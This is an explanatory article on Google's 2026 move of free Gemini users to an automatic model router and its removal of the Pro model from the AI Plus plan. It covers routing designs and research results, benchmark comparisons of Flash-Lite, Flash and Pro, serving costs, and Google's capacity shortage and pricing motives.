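In the first, a classifier estimates how hard a prompt is before any model answers it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and it is usually much smaller than the models it chooses between. To train one, a company can collect many old prompts, have both a small and a large model answer them, and have people or another model grade the answers. The classifier learns which kinds of prompt the small model tends to get wrong. It then scores each new prompt, and prompts above a certain score go to the large model.

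This is quick, because only one model has to write an answer. But it can be hard to tell how difficult a prompt is. A request to shorten a 2,000-word email is long but easy, while a one-line question about prime numbers may be very hard. According to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, a prompt's complexity already counts towards the usage limit, but Google can work that out after the answer by measuring the computing used, whereas a classifier has to guess in advance.

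The second design is a cascade. The small model answers every prompt first, and a checker decides whether the answer is good enough. The checker might be another model that grades answers, or it might ask the small model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. For programming, it could run the code. If the answer fails the check, the large model answers the original prompt from scratch.

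A cascade has more information to base its choice on, because it can judge an actual answer. But it uses more computing power on hard prompts and makes the user wait longer, since both models have to run. The app also can't show the small model's answer as it is being written without risking having to replace it partway through. And if the small model gives a wrong answer that looks convincing, the checker may accept it.

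HelenTech describes Auto as sending each prompt to a suitable model, which sounds more like a classifier than a cascade. But a short description for users would probably read the same way if Google used a cascade or a mixture of the two.

### When is the larger model worth using?

Either way, the router needs a rule for when a better answer justifies the extra cost. The standard one is to use the larger model if

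expected gain in quality > λ × extra cost

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is a price that the company sets. It states how much improvement the company requires for each extra unit of computing.

The invented costs in the earlier example were 1 unit for Flash-Lite and 5 for Flash, a difference of 4 units. If the company sets λ at 5 percentage points per unit, Flash has to raise the chance of a good answer by more than 20 percentage points to be chosen.

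| Prompt | Chance of a good answer from Flash-Lite | Chance of a good answer from Flash | Gain | Choice |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Shorten an email | 97% | 98% | 1 point | Flash-Lite |
| Find a subtle programming error | 40% | 75% | 35 points | Flash |
| Solve a problem that is too hard for both | 2% | 5% | 3 points | Flash-Lite |

The last row shows that a hard prompt doesn't always belong with the larger model, because the extra computing is mostly wasted if neither model is likely to solve it. A router that followed this rule would keep some of the hardest questions on Flash-Lite.

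The result also depends heavily on λ. If the company doubled it to 10 points per unit, Flash would need a gain of more than 40 points, and Auto would send the programming question to Flash-Lite too, even though the menu and the models had not changed.

### What have studies of routing found?

Routers can save a lot of money with little loss of quality, at least on standard tests. In *RouteLLM*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Ong and colleagues trained classifiers on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, then used them to choose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. The best results kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by more than 85% on a test of conversation, but only 45% on exam questions and 35% on school mathematics.

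*BEST-Route* (Ding et al., 2025) lets the router choose how many answers to request as well as which model to use. A small model can try a question several times, and the system keeps the best attempt. Several attempts by a small model can still cost less than one by a large model, and this approach cut costs by up to 60% while performance fell by less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond GPT-5*, built a router that grouped similar prompts and sent each new prompt to the model that had best balanced accuracy and cost on its group. The router chose among eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It matched the accuracy of the best single model at 27% lower cost. When set to save more, it reached only about 90% of that accuracy, at 63% lower cost.

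The best-known cascade, *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. That figure came from a narrow task, sorting news headlines about the price of gold, where cheap models could handle most of the headlines.

Google can't save that much by moving prompts from Flash to Flash-Lite, if its developer prices are a fair guide to its costs. Flash costs three to five times as much per token, so even sending every prompt to Flash-Lite would save only 67% to 80%, assuming both models use the same number of tokens. The tests also had answers that researchers could grade. A router's choices are harder to judge when someone asks for advice or help with a difficult letter.

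### An example with 100 prompts

Suppose free users send 100 prompts, of which 10 are hard. The router sends 7 of the hard prompts and 5 easy ones to the larger model. It leaves the rest, including the other 3 hard ones, with the smaller model.

The router chose the right model for 92 of the 100 prompts, but sending every prompt to the smaller model would have been right for 90. The router's results on hard prompts are more informative. It sent 70% of them to the larger model, but only 58% of the prompts it sent there were hard.

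To see the effect on answers, suppose both models handle every easy prompt well. On hard prompts, the larger model gives a good answer 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%. The larger model again costs 5 units and the smaller one 1 unit. All these figures are invented.

| Method | Total cost | Good answers to all 100 prompts | Good answers to the 10 hard prompts |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
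| Smaller model for everything | 100 | 93 | 3 |
| 12 prompts sent up at random | 148 | 93.6 | 3.6 |
| The router | 148 | 96.5 | 6.5 |
| A perfect router | 140 | 98 | 8 |
| Larger model for everything | 500 | 98 | 8 |

The router costs 70% less than using the larger model for everything, and users get only 1.5 fewer good answers per 100. A cascade that sent the same 12 prompts to the larger model would cost 160 units, because the smaller model would try those prompts first.

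However, only the answers to hard prompts get worse. Someone who mostly asks for summaries and recipes would notice nothing, but someone who uses Gemini only for hard programming problems would get a good answer 65% of the time instead of 80%. So a company can see almost no change in average quality even when some of its users have good reason to complain.

A free user who always used Flash-Lite before, whether by choice or by default, may now get better answers to hard questions.

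### Can users see which model answered?

Free users probably can't see which model answered a prompt. In the August version of the app, the text box showed the name of the selected model, so with Auto selected it would presumably just show "Auto". HelenTech's article, written with access to the new menu, describes Auto and the three effort levels below it but doesn't mention a label on the answers.

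The effort level doesn't reveal which model Gemini uses either. PCWPlus wrote that, in theory, none of the three levels determines the model. Google could design Auto to treat high effort as a sign that a prompt is hard, but there are no reports that it has.

Users have some indirect clues about which model answered. A slow answer might have come from a larger model, but Flash-Lite also takes longer at high effort. The usage percentage could be more informative. If Flash-Lite prompts still don't count towards the limit, a rise after an ordinary text question would suggest that Flash or the Pro model answered it.

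Asking Gemini which model it is isn't a reliable way to find out. A language model can't inspect itself to find its version number, so its answer can only come from its training or from information provided by the app, and either could be wrong.

### How did people react to OpenAI's router?

OpenAI had trouble with a similar system when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. A router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned before answering. At the same time, OpenAI removed older models from the menu, including GPT-4o, which many people were attached to.

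Users soon complained that GPT-5 was worse than what they had before, partly because of a fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the router had been down for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to make it clearer which one was answering.

OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and on August 12 it added a menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" options for GPT-5. Users had complained about losing a familiar model as well as about the router, so the complaints don't show how people would have reacted to routing alone.

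The router gave more people access to reasoning. Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%. Most free users had evidently never chosen one themselves. Auto could have a similar effect for Gemini users who never changed models, although Google is also taking the choice away from those who did.

According to Wired's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), OpenAI stopped choosing models automatically for users on its cheaper plans in December 2025. It made a fast model the default on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, but users could still select a reasoning model themselves. Under Google's October change, by contrast, free Gemini users can get a larger model only if Auto picks it.

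OpenAI disclosed more about its router than Google has about Auto. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI said the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Google hasn't said whether a phrase like that affects Auto, though free users lose nothing by trying one.

OpenAI also trained its router on user behavior, including when people switched models. If someone gets a weak answer and immediately chooses a larger model, that is good evidence that the router made a mistake. Free Gemini users can no longer switch, so Google gets this evidence only from subscribers, whose prompts may be quite different.

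### Do busy servers affect the choice?

Google hasn't disclosed whether server load affects Auto's choice, or what share of prompts Auto sends to larger models. "Most" prompts going to Flash-Lite could mean 60% or 99%. A free user who sends ten prompts a day would get a larger model about four times a day at 60%, but only about once every ten days at 99%.

Google has changed models because of demand before. Shortly before Google's I/O conference in May, Mohammed reported in *Gemini App Gets New Thinking Levels and App Integrations* that the app had used the "Thinking" model instead of Pro because demand for Pro was much higher at the time. This was one writer's observation, made months before free users moved to Auto.

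Google could easily do the same with Auto by raising λ at busy times, which would keep more prompts on Flash-Lite. A free user who sent the same question at noon and at midnight could then get answers from two different models, even though the menu showed "Auto" both times.

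## How much do Flash-Lite, Flash and the Pro model differ in ability?

Flash had mostly overtaken the Pro model before October. 3.6 Flash scored higher than 3.1 Pro on every test in Google's July comparison, so AI Plus subscribers stood to lose little by giving up 3.1 Pro. Free users lost more, because 3.5 Flash-Lite is clearly weaker than 3.6 Flash, especially on charts and long documents. Neither loss mattered as much as being without Gemini 4 Argon and the other newer models, which Google kept for its more expensive plans.

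### The three models on the same tests

Google publishes a model card, a technical summary with test results, for each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) compares that model with 3.1 Pro, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) gives the smallest model's results on the same tests. The first four rows below come from these two cards.

| Test | What the model has to do | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.6 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
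| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix or extend real software | 54.2% | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Answer questions about complex charts, without tools | 74.5% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| MRCR v2 | Find the right one of eight similar passages in up to 128,000 tokens | 72.2% | 91.8% | 84.9% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Do professional office work (a rating, not a percentage) | 1140 | 1421 | 965 |
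| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 18.0% | 40.2% (3.5 Flash) | 44.4% |

The Pro model's scores on SWE-Bench Pro and MRCR are the same high-effort scores that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) listed in February, so a weak setting doesn't explain why the model fell behind on those tests.

The most surprising result is in office work, where even Flash-Lite is well ahead of the Pro model. The office-work test, GDPval-AA, uses Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. On the usual scale, graders would prefer Flash-Lite's work to the Pro model's about 73% of the time, and 3.6 Flash's work to the Pro model's about 93% of the time. The jobs in the test take many steps, and Google worked heavily on multi-step tasks between February and July. The Pro model was already behind its competitors on an earlier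 version of the test in February.

Flash-Lite's tie with the Pro model on SWE-Bench Pro is less typical. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model does programming tasks by typing commands, Flash-Lite scored 54.0%, below the Pro model's 73.8% and 3.6 Flash's 78.0%.

Flash-Lite is furthest behind on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are harder than those most people ask a chatbot. Google's developer guide reports its score of 18.0% as an improvement on an older Flash model's 11.0%.

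None of the three model cards includes a test of how often the model gets ordinary facts wrong. The smaller models may know more about recent events, because Google says their training data ends in March 2026. 3.1 Pro came out in February, so its data must end earlier. But Google warned that the later 3.7 Flash's knowledge of some subjects might stop at January 2025, and the same could be true of 3.6 Flash. For a question about last week's news, a web search matters more than these dates.

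### When did Flash overtake the Pro model?

Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash were close by the end of May, with 57 and 55 points in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that combines many tests into one score. These figures come from lmlearning.cn's copy of the ranking, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*.

LLM Stats, a site that compares models, found that the Pro model still scored higher than 3.5 Flash on a few tests. It was 4.2 percentage points ahead on Humanity's Last Exam and 5 points ahead on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. It was also 7.6 points ahead at finding passages in long documents.

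3.6 Flash removed the last of these advantages in July. Whether it also removed the other two is unclear, because Google left both tests out of the July comparison. In August, Google DeepMind reported that 3.6 Flash scored 51.2% on HLE-Verified, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. That score isn't directly comparable with the Pro model's 44.4%, which is from the original exam.

Some evidence also suggests that Flash isn't the better model overall. In the July model card, Google called 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model" when explaining why it hadn't repeated all its safety tests for 3.6 Flash. Google may have meant that Pro was better across a wider range of subjects than the ten or so results in the table cover, or it may have reused a sentence from an earlier card.

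An AI Plus subscriber who switched from 3.1 Pro to 3.6 Flash would probably get equal or better results on most work. The most likely exceptions are very hard academic questions and abstract puzzles.

Flash caught up because Google kept updating it after February but left the Pro model unchanged.

### Does high effort close the gap for Flash-Lite?

High effort probably helps Flash-Lite, but not enough to match Flash. The independent scores are hard to compare because they come from different settings.

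Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* gives the model 12 points on its index, against a median of 21 for comparable models. Two pages in the model directory ApXML, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite*, collect scores from several testers:

| Test | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.6 Flash |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Artificial Analysis index | 12 (effort not stated) | 34 (high effort) |
| LiveBench average, a mix of questions with checkable answers | 64% (high effort) | 74% (high effort) |
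| Text Arena, a rating from people's votes between two answers | 1455 (effort not stated) | 1483 (high effort) |

These index scores are much lower than the ones from May because Artificial Analysis has since changed its test, so a score of 12 or 34 can't be compared with the Pro model's 57. 3.6 Flash itself scored 52 in August. The current version of the test, 5.0, covers knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, as the AI writer Sebastian Raschka explains.

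Flash-Lite scores about a third as high as Flash on the index, but 86% as high on LiveBench, where both models ran at high effort. Effort may explain part of that difference. Flash-Lite produced 43.8 million tokens during the index tests, compared with a median of 109 million, which would fit a low effort setting. But the two tests also use different questions, so the comparison doesn't show how many points high effort adds.

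Google's scores probably come from tests at high effort. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for 3.1 Flash-Lite, the previous version, says Google used high effort unless it noted otherwise. If Google did the same for 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model is about 11 percentage points behind 3.6 Flash on charts and 20 behind on long documents even at high effort. A free user at the low setting would presumably get worse results than the table shows.

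More effort doesn't always help a larger model either. In the May ranking, 3.5 Flash scored 55 points both at medium effort and in its main entry. Google tested 3.1 Pro on cybersecurity tasks with and without Deep Think and found no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable, even with a lot of extra computing.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* recommends minimal effort, the default for developers, for sorting text and pulling out simple information. Google's developer guide suggests a higher level for planning, and trying both minimal and high for documents. The lowest option in the app is "low", and it is reasonable to start there and raise the level only if the first answer is poor.

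All of Google's scores may differ from the performance people get in the app, because the setup is different. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* for 3.5 Flash, Google ran its tests through the developer service. The app adds its own instructions and tools, and may use different effort settings. Free users also can't run the 128,000-token test in the table, because their context window is limited to 32,000 tokens.

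### How Gemini 4 Argon changed the comparison

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026), AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers got Gemini 4 Argon on October 13. Free users had lost their choice of model four days earlier.

Google says Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which measures work in areas such as finance, law, tax and coding. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) also reports Google's figures from its own engineers, who submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes when they used Argon in Antigravity.

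These results suggest that the model is strong, but they don't measure its lead over Flash or Flash-Lite. First place could mean a lead of one point or twenty, and the engineers' results depend on their tools as well as the model.

The gap between the plans had in any case opened before Argon. DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, shows how quickly Google's models improved during 2026:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Cheapest plan for choosing it in mid-October |
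| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 3.1 Pro | 12% | AI Plus, until November 13 |
| 3.6 Flash | 49% | AI Plus |
| 3.7 Flash | 65% | AI Pro, only through Spark |
| 3.8 Flash | 74% | AI Pro |

The last figure comes from Agentpedia's guide to the 3.8 Flash launch, and the others from Google's model cards. The table assumes that AI Plus still had 3.6 Flash, which Google hasn't confirmed. *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google limited 3.8 Flash to the same two plans in Search.

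On this test, 3.6 Flash, which was available on AI Plus, scored 37 percentage points higher than the old Pro model Google was removing. AI Plus didn't include 3.8 Flash, which scored another 25 points higher. For programming, not having the newer models mattered much more to AI Plus subscribers than losing the Pro model.

### Did other Gemini 4 models reach the cheaper plans?

At least one of them, Hydrogen, probably did. Google released three more Gemini 4 models in November:

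| Model | Release | Purpose | Consumer plans |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Carbon | November 10 | Google's most capable model | AI Ultra |
| Hydrogen | November 12 | Fast model for everyday tasks | Reportedly everyone |
| Neon | November 18 | Complex coding and analysis at lower cost | Unclear |

Google first released Carbon to a small group of cybersecurity specialists in late October. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports the wider release, which also included businesses and paying developers. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes Neon as a cheaper model with close to the best performance.

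Gemini 4 Hydrogen matters most for the cheaper plans. Kavukcuoglu called it a "daily driver" (*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026), and Gizchina said it puts speed ahead of deep reasoning (*Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search*, 2026). The Japanese site すまほん!! called it the newest model in the Flash line and said in its headline that anyone could use it (*Googleが新型高速AI。Flashならぬ「Gemini 4 Hydrogen」発表、誰でも使える！*, 2026).

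If that includes the Gemini app, AI Plus subscribers got a new model one day before they were due to lose the Pro model. As a successor to 3.8 Flash, Hydrogen would probably be far better than 3.1 Pro at programming. But "anyone" could also mean anyone using Google Search, which got an upgrade at the same time. Free users might get Hydrogen's answers through Auto without being able to select Hydrogen.

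Argon may have been available only briefly. McNeal reported in a December article on AI Ultra that Google had removed both Argon and 3.8 Flash, so by then the comparison for subscribers was probably with Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon.

### Which everyday tasks need a larger model?

No one seems to have tested these models on ordinary tasks in the app, so the following advice is inferred from the scores above.

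For **rewriting an email**, the choice of model hardly matters. 3.6 Flash leads Flash-Lite by 28 points in Text Arena, which means people would prefer Flash's answer about 54% of the time. Someone who cares a lot about style might notice more of a difference with Argon, which Google says repeats itself less, avoids clichés and follows instructions about tone better than earlier Gemini models.

Flash is worth using to check a contract, if the plan allows it, because missing one clause can be expensive. A 20-page contract is about 13,000 tokens, so it fits in the free plan's context window. Flash-Lite's weakness on long documents should matter less at that length than in a test with up to 128,000 tokens.

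3.6 Flash is better than 3.1 Pro at finding passages, so there is little reason to want 3.1 Pro for this. 3.6 Flash also scored 85.1% on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. But it scored only 22.0% on GDP.pdf, which tests expert understanding of PDF documents, and 3.7 Flash scored only 34.0%, so important clauses are worth checking by hand whichever model is used. A bundle of more than about 190 pages won't fit in the AI Plus context window, and the larger window on AI Pro may matter more than the choice of model.

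Whether Flash-Lite is good enough for **debugging a program** depends on the program's size. It can probably find a mistake in a short script, and there is little to lose by trying it first. For an error that involves several files, Terminal-Bench, where it scores 24 points below 3.6 Flash, is a better guide than SWE-Bench Pro, where the gap is small. Both tests let the model run code and try again, but someone who pastes code into a chat may have to run each fix and report the result, so every wrong suggestion takes more of their time.

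An AI Plus subscriber should do better at this with 3.6 Flash than with the Pro model, except possibly in the appearance of a website. Google's developer guide says 3.6 Flash writes better working code, but that human evaluators preferred the layout and styling of earlier models. Google suggests giving the model explicit design instructions.

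## Why did Google restrict the models?

Google hasn't given a reason. The most likely explanation is that it moved free users to Auto mainly to save computing capacity, which was short throughout 2026, and took the Pro model off AI Plus mainly to make AI Pro more attractive. The cost of serving people who pay little or nothing probably mattered in both cases.

Google listed the new limits on its support page without explaining them. The closest thing to an official explanation is about a different product, the AI Studio website, where Google stopped offering Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash for free. Developers could still use both for free through the API. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Are Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash now paid models*, Google made the change "to save compute for other models". The reply reads like an answer from Google staff. Another user in the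 thread suspected that Google wanted to make more money from 2.5 Pro before shutting it down.

### How much does a smaller model save?

Google's developer prices give a rough idea of what each model costs to run. Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for 3.5 Flash-Lite, compared with $1.50 and $7.50 for 3.6 Flash. Reasoning tokens count as output.

| Request | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.6 Flash | Ratio |
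| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | $0.0028 | $0.0090 | 3.2 |
| 20,000-token document in, 1,000 out | $0.0085 | $0.0375 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 in, 1,000 out, and both models reason for 2,000 tokens | $0.0078 | $0.0240 | 3.1 |
| The same, but only Flash reasons | $0.0028 | $0.0240 | 8.6 |

Suppose Auto sends 10% of prompts like the one in the first row to Flash and the rest to Flash-Lite. The average price is then

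0.9 × $0.0028 + 0.1 × $0.0090 = $0.00342

which is 62% less than using Flash for everything. The 10% is only an assumption.

If both models reason for longer, using the same number of tokens, the cost difference per prompt grows from about 0.6 cents to 1.6 cents, though the ratio hardly changes. If only Flash reasons, as in the last row, the same 10% mix costs about 80% less than using Flash for everything. That row is closest to the default effort levels for developers.

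Free users can cancel out some of this saving with the new effort levels. A Flash-Lite answer with about 2,500 tokens of reasoning costs as much as a Flash answer with none. Google gave free users a "high" setting on the same day, which suggests that minimizing spending on each free prompt wasn't its only aim.

These are list prices, not Google's costs. They include any profit Google makes and depend on what competitors charge. If Google earns a large margin on one model and almost none on the other, the ratio between its costs would be quite different from 3.2.

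The 62% saving is also based on the assumption that free users previously sent every prompt to Flash. Many of them probably used Flash-Lite already. If half of their prompts went to Flash-Lite, the old average cost was $0.0059 and the saving is 42%.

### Could Google afford to keep serving free users?

It almost certainly could. The Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by late October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). If each of them sent 30 prompts a month of the size in the first row, and Google saved the full 62% on every one, the saving at list prices would be about $167 million a month, or $2 billion a year. The number of prompts is invented, and the calculation treats everyone as a free user who had always chosen Flash.

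Two billion dollars is about 1% of what Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend on data centers, servers and other long-lived assets in 2026. Alphabet also had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June.

The cost of each answer had also been falling. Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, as saying the company cut Gemini's "serving unit costs" by 78% over 2025. After a cut of that size, the same money pays for about four and a half times as much use, while the number of people using the app rose by only about half in the year to October 2026. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said that answers in AI Mode cost less than at any time since its launch.

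But these figures don't rule out a rise in the cost per user. Pichai didn't define the unit. If he meant a token, a model that reasons for longer can cost more per answer even as each token gets cheaper. Google's 3.5 Flash, launched in May, used far more computing than the previous Flash model.

Google also earns little directly from free users of the Gemini app. Asked about advertising in the app on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said the company was focusing on the free tier and subscriptions and was "not rushing anything". He expected ad formats that worked in AI Mode to work in the app too. Until Google introduces them, answering a free user's question in the app costs money and brings in no advertising revenue, whereas someone who asks the same question in Search may see an ad.

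Cost gives Google a reason to prefer Flash-Lite for free users, but it doesn't explain why Google acted in October, since the company had been paying to give everyone larger models for most of the year.

### Was Google short of computing capacity?

In April, Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai told investors that the company was "compute constrained in the near term." He said revenue from Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI services to businesses, would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand.

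The shortage continued into the summer. On the July call, Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said demand "still outpaces" investment even though Google had greatly increased its capacity over three years, according to AllMind's transcript. She said the company would rent more capacity from other firms in the third quarter while it built its own. Google accepted lower profit margins to do this, which suggests the shortage was serious.

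Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 twice, from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion in April and to $195–205 billion in July. The April increase was for the acquisition of Intersect. Ashkenazi attributed the July increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity to meet demand.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Capital spending | $35.7 billion | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
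| Free cash flow | $10.1 billion | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Growth in Google Cloud revenue over a year | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Tokens a minute through Google's model APIs | 16 billion | 22 billion | Nearly 32 billion |

Free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capital spending. The third-quarter figures come from two articles by Rijo, the one on the app and *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), and from EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). To meet its plan for the year, Alphabet would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than in any of the first three.

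The Gemini app grew more slowly than demand from developers. It had 750 million monthly users in February and 950 million in July, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*, and about 1 billion in October, a third more than in February. Over roughly the same period, the number of tokens developers processed per minute through Google's APIs more than tripled from 10 billion.

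These measures aren't directly comparable, because a user may send more or longer prompts than before. Still, user growth alone probably didn't cause the shortage. Developers and businesses also wanted much more computing, and they were paying for it by the token.

### What a free prompt costs during a shortage

Answering a free user's prompt costs Google little more than electricity if the chip would otherwise be idle. When capacity is short, Google also gives up the revenue it could have earned by using the chip for something else, such as serving a paying developer.

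The list prices are therefore a reasonable guide to the revenue Google loses when a free prompt takes the place of a paid one, though they may be a poor guide to what it pays to run Flash. The estimate is too high for quiet hours, and for any chips that Google can't easily move between the app and its cloud business.

In both the April and July calls, Pichai described how Google divides up its computing. Training new models comes first. After that, he said in July, Google gives priority to "core product areas like Search, YouTube" and to Cloud. He didn't name the Gemini app in that answer, although he went on to mention serving consumers as well as businesses. The app has a billion users and is important to Google, but if Google needs spare capacity, free use of its larger models is an obvious place to look, because Google can reduce that use without breaking a contract.

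Google also has to set aside machines for each model it offers, because a chip can run only a model that is loaded into its memory. In July, Google was training Gemini 4, and Pichai said that competing at the frontier would take "much larger base models". Larger models generally need more chips to run. By October, Google needed chips for Gemini 4 Argon while still running 3.1 Pro and several versions of Flash.

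Pro capacity in particular had shown signs of running short. Ludditus' *Some changes in Gemini AI* (2026), a May blog post, quotes a Reddit user with a paid plan who selected 3.1 Pro for the first message of the day and got an answer from Flash, with the explanation that "Pro is in high demand." This is one person's complaint, but it matches Mohammed's observation from the same month that the app was using a smaller model in place of Pro.

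### Did computing capacity grow fast enough?

Google probably did not have enough computing capacity, although Alphabet was spending heavily to expand it. Alphabet's capital spending was $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and was 44% higher in the third quarter than in the first. In each of the first two quarters, about 60% of its investment in technical infrastructure went into servers and 40% into data centers and networking equipment.

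Newer chips also do more work for the same money. In April, Alphabet introduced a chip for running models and said it had 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation.

All this might have been enough if Google had only needed to serve more people using AI in the same way as a year earlier.

But the amount of work per customer was growing too. Google's API traffic doubled between the first and third quarters, and since the end of 2025 it has grown at a rate that would multiply it four to five times in a year. An agent that writes software for an hour can use as many tokens as a casual app user does in months.

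A server adds no usable capacity until it is running in a data center with enough electricity. Some of the money Alphabet spent in 2026 may not add capacity until later, so the company could spend heavily and still have a shortage.

### Does a shortage explain the AI Plus change?

It better explains the change for free users, because saving the larger models for prompts that need them is a sensible way to ration a scarce resource. If Google had only wanted to push free users into paying, it could have withheld Flash and the Pro model from them, as its original table seemed to indicate it would.

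Google already rationed computing for AI Plus subscribers with a compute-based limit. Subscribers who used the Pro model reached that limit sooner, so the maximum computing each could use was about the same with or without Pro. Removing Pro saves computing only if subscribers use less of their allowance as a result.

Many users probably use less of their allowance with Flash than they would with Pro, because most subscribers never reach their limit and the same ten prompts a day use less of the allowance on Flash. Google also frees up the machines that ran 3.1 Pro if few enough people still need it. But it could have saved much of the same computing power by counting each Pro prompt more heavily against the allowance, or by sending some prompts to Flash at busy times.

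Google was also due to give AI Pro subscribers Deep Think. A company that only wanted to reduce its computing use wouldn't normally do that. Usage limits restrict the extra computing, but the decision suggests that Google was moving its most expensive features toward people who pay more.

Google's chip sales also support this explanation. In the second quarter, Google began delivering its own AI chips, called TPUs, to customers' data centers. It was short of computing capacity at the time, so it had decided that some chips were worth more sold than used for its own products. Pichai presented these deals partly as a way to balance outside demand against Google's needs, since Google doesn't have to provide the buildings for these chips.

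### Did Google want to sell more AI Pro plans?

Google probably limited AI Plus because the plan had become an attractive alternative to AI Pro. When AI Plus reached the United States in January, 9to5Google considered whether AI Pro subscribers should downgrade. It suggested using the "Thinking" option for most things and saving the 30 daily Pro prompts for when they were needed. Google lost $12 a month for each AI Pro subscriber who downgraded.

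Downgrading from AI Pro to AI Plus became more tempting in June, when Google cut the price of AI Plus to $4.99. Subscribers who switched could save $15 a month and still use the same Pro model, mainly giving up some usage, a larger context window and some storage. Removing the Pro model from AI Plus gave AI Pro subscribers another reason not to downgrade.

Google's revenue holds steady if one AI Plus subscriber upgrades to AI Pro for every three who cancel, because each upgrade adds $15 a month and each cancellation loses $4.99. This estimate leaves out the cost of AI Pro's extra benefits, but also the computing Google saves when subscribers cancel.

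The calculation is different for subscribers with more storage. In June, 9to5Google reported that Google's $9.99 2 TB storage plan had officially become a version of AI Plus. These subscribers would pay only $10 more for AI Pro, which has included 5 TB since April. They may find the upgrade easier to justify, but Google also loses more if they cancel, so it would need one upgrade for every cancellation to break even.

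Google loses no subscription revenue if free users leave, and the October change gave them a new reason to pay. AI Plus, at $4.99 a month, lost its best-known model, but it now has an advantage over the free plan because its subscribers can choose Flash.

Alphabet's subscriber figures don't show whether AI Plus was drawing people away from AI Pro. In April, it reported 350 million paid subscriptions, a total that includes YouTube and ordinary storage plans. Pichai called the first quarter the strongest yet for Google's consumer AI plans, and Ashkenazi said in July that demand for them drove growth in Google One. Neither gave separate numbers for AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra, so the demand they described could include people who moved from the $19.99 plan to the $4.99 one.

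Revenue from subscriptions, platforms and devices grew 15% in the second quarter, down from 19% in the first. The slowdown is consistent with a shift toward cheaper plans, but the category also includes YouTube subscriptions and phones, and exchange rates raised first-quarter growth. The June price cut came too late in the quarter to have had much effect.

### Does the timing point to sales?

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, according to Li, and updated the support page the same week. It began releasing Argon in the app four days after free users moved to Auto. Mehta also connected the limits to the release, writing that Google was "tugging the reins" on usage beforehand.

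The timing makes a connection with Gemini 4 likely, but it fits two explanations. Google may have wanted to sell more expensive plans, since it made the cheaper plans worse and the more expensive ones better within two weeks, while many people were reading about its new model. It may also have been short of chips, because a company about to launch a large model has to find chips to run it.

The later date for AI Plus is slightly more informative. If Google had urgently needed the chips that ran the Pro model for AI Plus subscribers, it would have had good reason to act before Argon's release, but it let them keep using the model for another month. However, Google may simply have owed paying customers more notice, and it also released the even more capable Gemini 4 Carbon three days before the November deadline.

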